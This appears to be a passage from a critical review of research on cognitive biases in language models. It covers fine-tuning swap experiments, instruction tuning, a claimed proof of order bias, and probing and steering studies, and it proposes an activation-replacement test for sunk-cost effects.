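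They first fine-tuned each model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. Differences between these runs come from chance, and some were large. For example, OLMo's status-quo bias score was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in the three runs. Anyone who compares two models after a single training run each could therefore mistake chance for an effect of the data.

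Itzhak and colleagues next fine-tuned each model on the other's data, again with three seeds, which made twelve models in all. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. If the fine-tuning data determine the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar scores, whereas if the pretrained model determines them, the similarity should be between models that started from the same one.

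| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 |

The pretrained model mattered more, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining. But the grouping is weak, since models built on different pretrained models were only 12% further apart than those built on the same one. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the swap can't separate the effect of the pretraining text from the effect of the architecture.

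The same pattern appeared in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose architectures are more alike. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so a random division would group them correctly by pretrained model one time in ten, and even a perfect grouping could not have met the study's 5% significance threshold.

The experiment may also understate the effect of fine-tuning. To save computation, the researchers trained only a limited set of added parameters and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The original Flan-T5, trained without these limits, scored 0.90 for favouring its own group and 0.86 for status-quo bias. The researchers' three versions averaged 0.19 on both.

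The 32 biases include escalation of commitment, a form of sunk-cost effect. Its score, averaged over seeds, was between 0.00 and 0.06 for every combination of model and data, and Itzhak and colleagues treat anything below about 0.09 as indistinguishable from zero. These models barely had a sunk-cost effect, so we can't use their general conclusion about biases to infer where one would come from.

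### Biases that appear with instruction tuning

An earlier study by three of the same researchers and a colleague, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), seems to point the other way. It compared models before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers). One test offered a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Another divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000. A cautious chooser can reasonably take the $3,000 in the first test, but under expected utility theory they should then also prefer it in the second. People often switch, which psychologists call the certainty effect. The score for this effect rose from 0.03 in Mistral to 0.29 in its instruction-tuned version, and from 0.00 in GPT-3 to 0.67 in a later model in the same series. The Mistral comparison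 better isolates the effect of instruction tuning, because OpenAI hasn't published everything that changed between its two models.

These models are now several generations old. The two studies can be reconciled because they made different comparisons. The earlier one compared tuned models with untuned ones. Every model in the swap received some form of instruction tuning, so the swap can't show what happens without it. The scores for one form of belief bias show how both results can hold. These scores measure how much more often a model accepts a valid argument when its conclusion is believable than when it concerns invented objects.

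| Pretrained model | Before tuning | Three runs on Tulu-2 | Three runs on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |

Neither model showed much of this bias before instruction tuning. Afterwards, all six OLMo scores were negative and all six T5 scores were positive, whichever data the researchers used. Here, instruction tuning brought out a tendency whose direction depended on the pretrained model.

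Low scores before tuning may also mean that a model couldn't do the task. In tests where an inferior third product can sway the choice between two others, the original GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option, ignoring price and quality, so it could hardly show a human bias in weighing them. When Itzhak and colleagues added examples of the question format to the prompt, untuned Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples, so Mistral apparently had the tendency before tuning. The other untuned models' scores stayed low, so this explanation doesn't cover every case. The researchers also scored untuned models by the likelihood of each answer and tuned models by the text they wrote, though a small check suggested that this made little difference.

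### Whether one-way reading makes bias unavoidable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) trace some biases to the model's architecture in *Bias by Necessity*. They claim to prove that favouring early information, anchoring and sensitivity to order are unavoidable in models that read in one direction. If so, these biases would be part of the best policy such a model can follow, at least when it reads its input only once.

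The proofs concern attention, the mechanism by which each token uses information from others, and make three assumptions. First, attention weights are never negative, and at least one token uses information from an earlier one. Second, no token uses information from a later one. Third, the model's output depends on both the content and the position of the tokens.

The first theorem states that for any such model, reordering some text changes the probability of some output. This is true, but it follows almost directly from the third assumption, which a network that reads in both directions and keeps track of position would also satisfy. It also has to be true of any useful model, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things. The theorem doesn't show that order matters where it shouldn't, as in a list of options, or that the model favours whatever comes first.

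Wu and colleagues connect the theorem to early information by arguing that earlier tokens always receive more total attention. This holds if every token divides its attention equally between itself and all earlier tokens. Three tokens would then receive totals of 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. But the proof doesn't account for later tokens attending more to one position than to another. If the second token gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to the first, and the third gives 0.9 to the second and 0.05 each to the first and itself, the first token receives 1.15 and the second 1.80. All three assumptions can still hold in this case, so the general claim is false.

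According to the anchoring theorem, an irrelevant number earlier in the prompt must affect the answer. Attention carries information about the number forward, but later processing can discard it. Wu and colleagues estimate that a typical model's answer must contain at least 4.6 bits of information about the anchor (3.2 nats in their paper). Their own experiment used only two anchors per question, so an answer could contain at most one bit about which anchor was in the prompt. The theorem also fits poorly with *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, where anchors had no measurable effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of facts it knew.

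### What it takes to correct for order

The third theorem gives the number of runs needed to remove order effects by averaging the model's results over every possible order. With *n* items this takes *n*! runs, or 3,628,800 for ten items. That is correct for this method, but others need fewer runs. A program could sort the items alphabetically before the model reads them, so that every original order produces the same prompt. The model might still favour items early in the alphabet. If the model can score each item separately, using ten prompts with one item each would remove that problem too.

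Approximate correction is also much cheaper than the theorem's headline suggests. Wu and colleagues show that averaging over *k* random orders leaves an expected error of at most

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

in the probability of an answer. A hundred orders bring this down to 0.05, regardless of the number of items. Wu and colleagues nonetheless argue that because exact correction takes factorial time, biased but efficient processing is resource-rational. This doesn't follow, because a model doesn't have to choose between one order and all 3,628,800. It can try a few more orders whenever the gain in accuracy is worth the cost.

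A model that reasons in writing has read all the items before it starts, so it can list and compare them in a different order. If the prompt contains the items twice, tokens in the second copy can draw on every item in the first. The first theorem still applies to such models, but it sets no minimum size for the effect, which could be too small to matter. Xiao and Yu's order test is consistent with this, since only Qwen3-Next still showed a clear effect when the prompt contained all the evidence.

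Wu and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Each model answered 200 questions with an irrelevant number at one of eight positions in the text. An exponential curve in which earlier numbers have more influence explained 89% of the variation. This is evidence of a position effect in those models, but tests on them can't show that every possible model would have one.

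They also tested people, and report that a number had more influence when it came before the background information than after it. They put the difference at 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. However, the averages they report (0.51 and 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23) imply a difference of about 0.79, which is above that range. Even a correct prediction would have been weak support for the theorems, because it relied on a constant they had calibrated on earlier studies of anchoring in people.

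### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for a bias in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something, such as the model's answer, from these numbers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Their first probes distinguished biased prompts from control prompts more than 99% of the time, even in the earliest layers, where a model has done little processing. The control prompts contained an instruction to think carefully, and Huang and colleagues realised that the probes were simply detecting that instruction.

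They then added similar guidance about a mental shortcut to both sets of prompts, encouraging the model to rely on the shortcut in one set and warning against it in the other. The new probes were right 97.8% of the time, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the models represent the biases internally. But the probes learned to identify which advice the prompt contained, not whether the answer was biased, and a model could represent the advice clearly and still ignore it.

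*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe trained to separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones may detect the answer the model has already reached instead of the reasoning behind it.

A stronger test is to change the activations and observe what the model does, which researchers call steering. Huang and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between their two kinds of prompt and subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered. The share of biased answers fell by 26–32%.

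As a control, Huang and colleagues tried changes of the same size in random directions, which worked about as well. Across the eight combinations of model and type of bias, the learned directions lowered the bias score by an average of 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and the random directions did better in three cases. They still think the learned directions capture something meaningful because of the small average advantage, but their results are better evidence that disturbing a model changes its answers.

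A model whose internals have been altered may give fewer biased answers because it can no longer answer properly. In preliminary tests, steering at a strength of 1 reduced accuracy to zero on ten easy questions, such as the capital of France. The large reductions in Llama's bias came at strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. Huang and colleagues checked that Llama kept its general abilities at a strength of 0.1, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%.

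Steering a model's internal features may isolate one influence on its decisions better than a prompt can, provided that the feature represents what the researchers think it does. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), strengthening a feature associated with risk aversion changed a model's investment choices gradually. Telling the model to be risk averse caused abrupt changes and also affected its representations of other economic concepts.

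### From a signal to a choice

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, separate three questions that probing studies can easily confuse: whether a probe can detect the information, whether the model's choices vary with the internal signal, and whether changing the signal changes the choice.

One study tested four open-weight models on all 144 games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes. The study also calculated how strongly the payoffs in each game favoured the action that game theory recommends. Probes could detect the direction of this incentive in every model. That alone doesn't show that a model used the incentive, since in most of the models probes could also detect a single payoff, which involves no comparison of outcomes.

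Ferraz and colleagues then asked whether the internal signal helped predict a model's choices after allowing for the actual incentive. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, a signal one standard deviation stronger predicted a rise of about five percentage points in the rate of choosing the recommended action. The signal did not help predict choices in the untuned version, although the two versions made almost identical choices. Instruction tuning had apparently changed how the model reached its decisions without much changing the decisions. When the researchers strengthened the signal directly, its effect on preferences also differed between models.

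A model's written reasoning may not show which information it used. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies decisions, such as whether to call a tool, that a model may have encoded before it writes out its reasons. The paper suppresses or injects the signal for the decision and examines how the reasoning changes. An agent that writes "we have already invested ten searches" may likewise be justifying a choice it made earlier for another reason.

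For sunk costs, finding a signal is the easy part. If the prompt mentions past spending, a probe will probably be able to detect it, because the model has read the prompt. To test whether the signal matters, a researcher could use a pair of matched contexts, one with past spending and one without. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> be the probabilities of continuing in each. The researcher would then run the context with past spending again, but replace the signal with its value from the other context. If the probability of continuing is now *q*<sub>r</sub>, the share of the effect that the replacement removes is

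$$\frac{q_1 - q_r}{q_1 - q_0}$$

Suppose the model continues a project 60% of the time when there is past spending and 40% of the time when there is none. Replacing the signal lowers the 60% to 45%, which removes three-quarters of the effect. If random changes of the same size also lower the rate to 45%, the signal has no special role. If they leave it near 60%, and the model can still answer other questions about the project after the replacement, the signal probably influences the choice.

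Tracing requires a model that shows the effect, which rules out gpt-oss-120B. Qwen3-Next is a better candidate, because its weights are public and Xiao and Yu found that it changed direction much less often after a dead-end history. Tracing might also show whether past effort contributes to this drop.

Even a signal that influences the choice could be part of sensible reasoning, if the model treats past spending as evidence, as the forgetful investor did. To check, the researcher could state the project's prospects in full and ask the model how likely the project is to succeed. If replacing the signal changed both the stated probability and the choice, the model would probably still be treating past spending as evidence, and the researcher would then need to ask whether that was justified given the stated prospects. If only the choice changed, the model would seem to be giving weight to past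 spending for its own sake, which is an error if the user cares only about future results.
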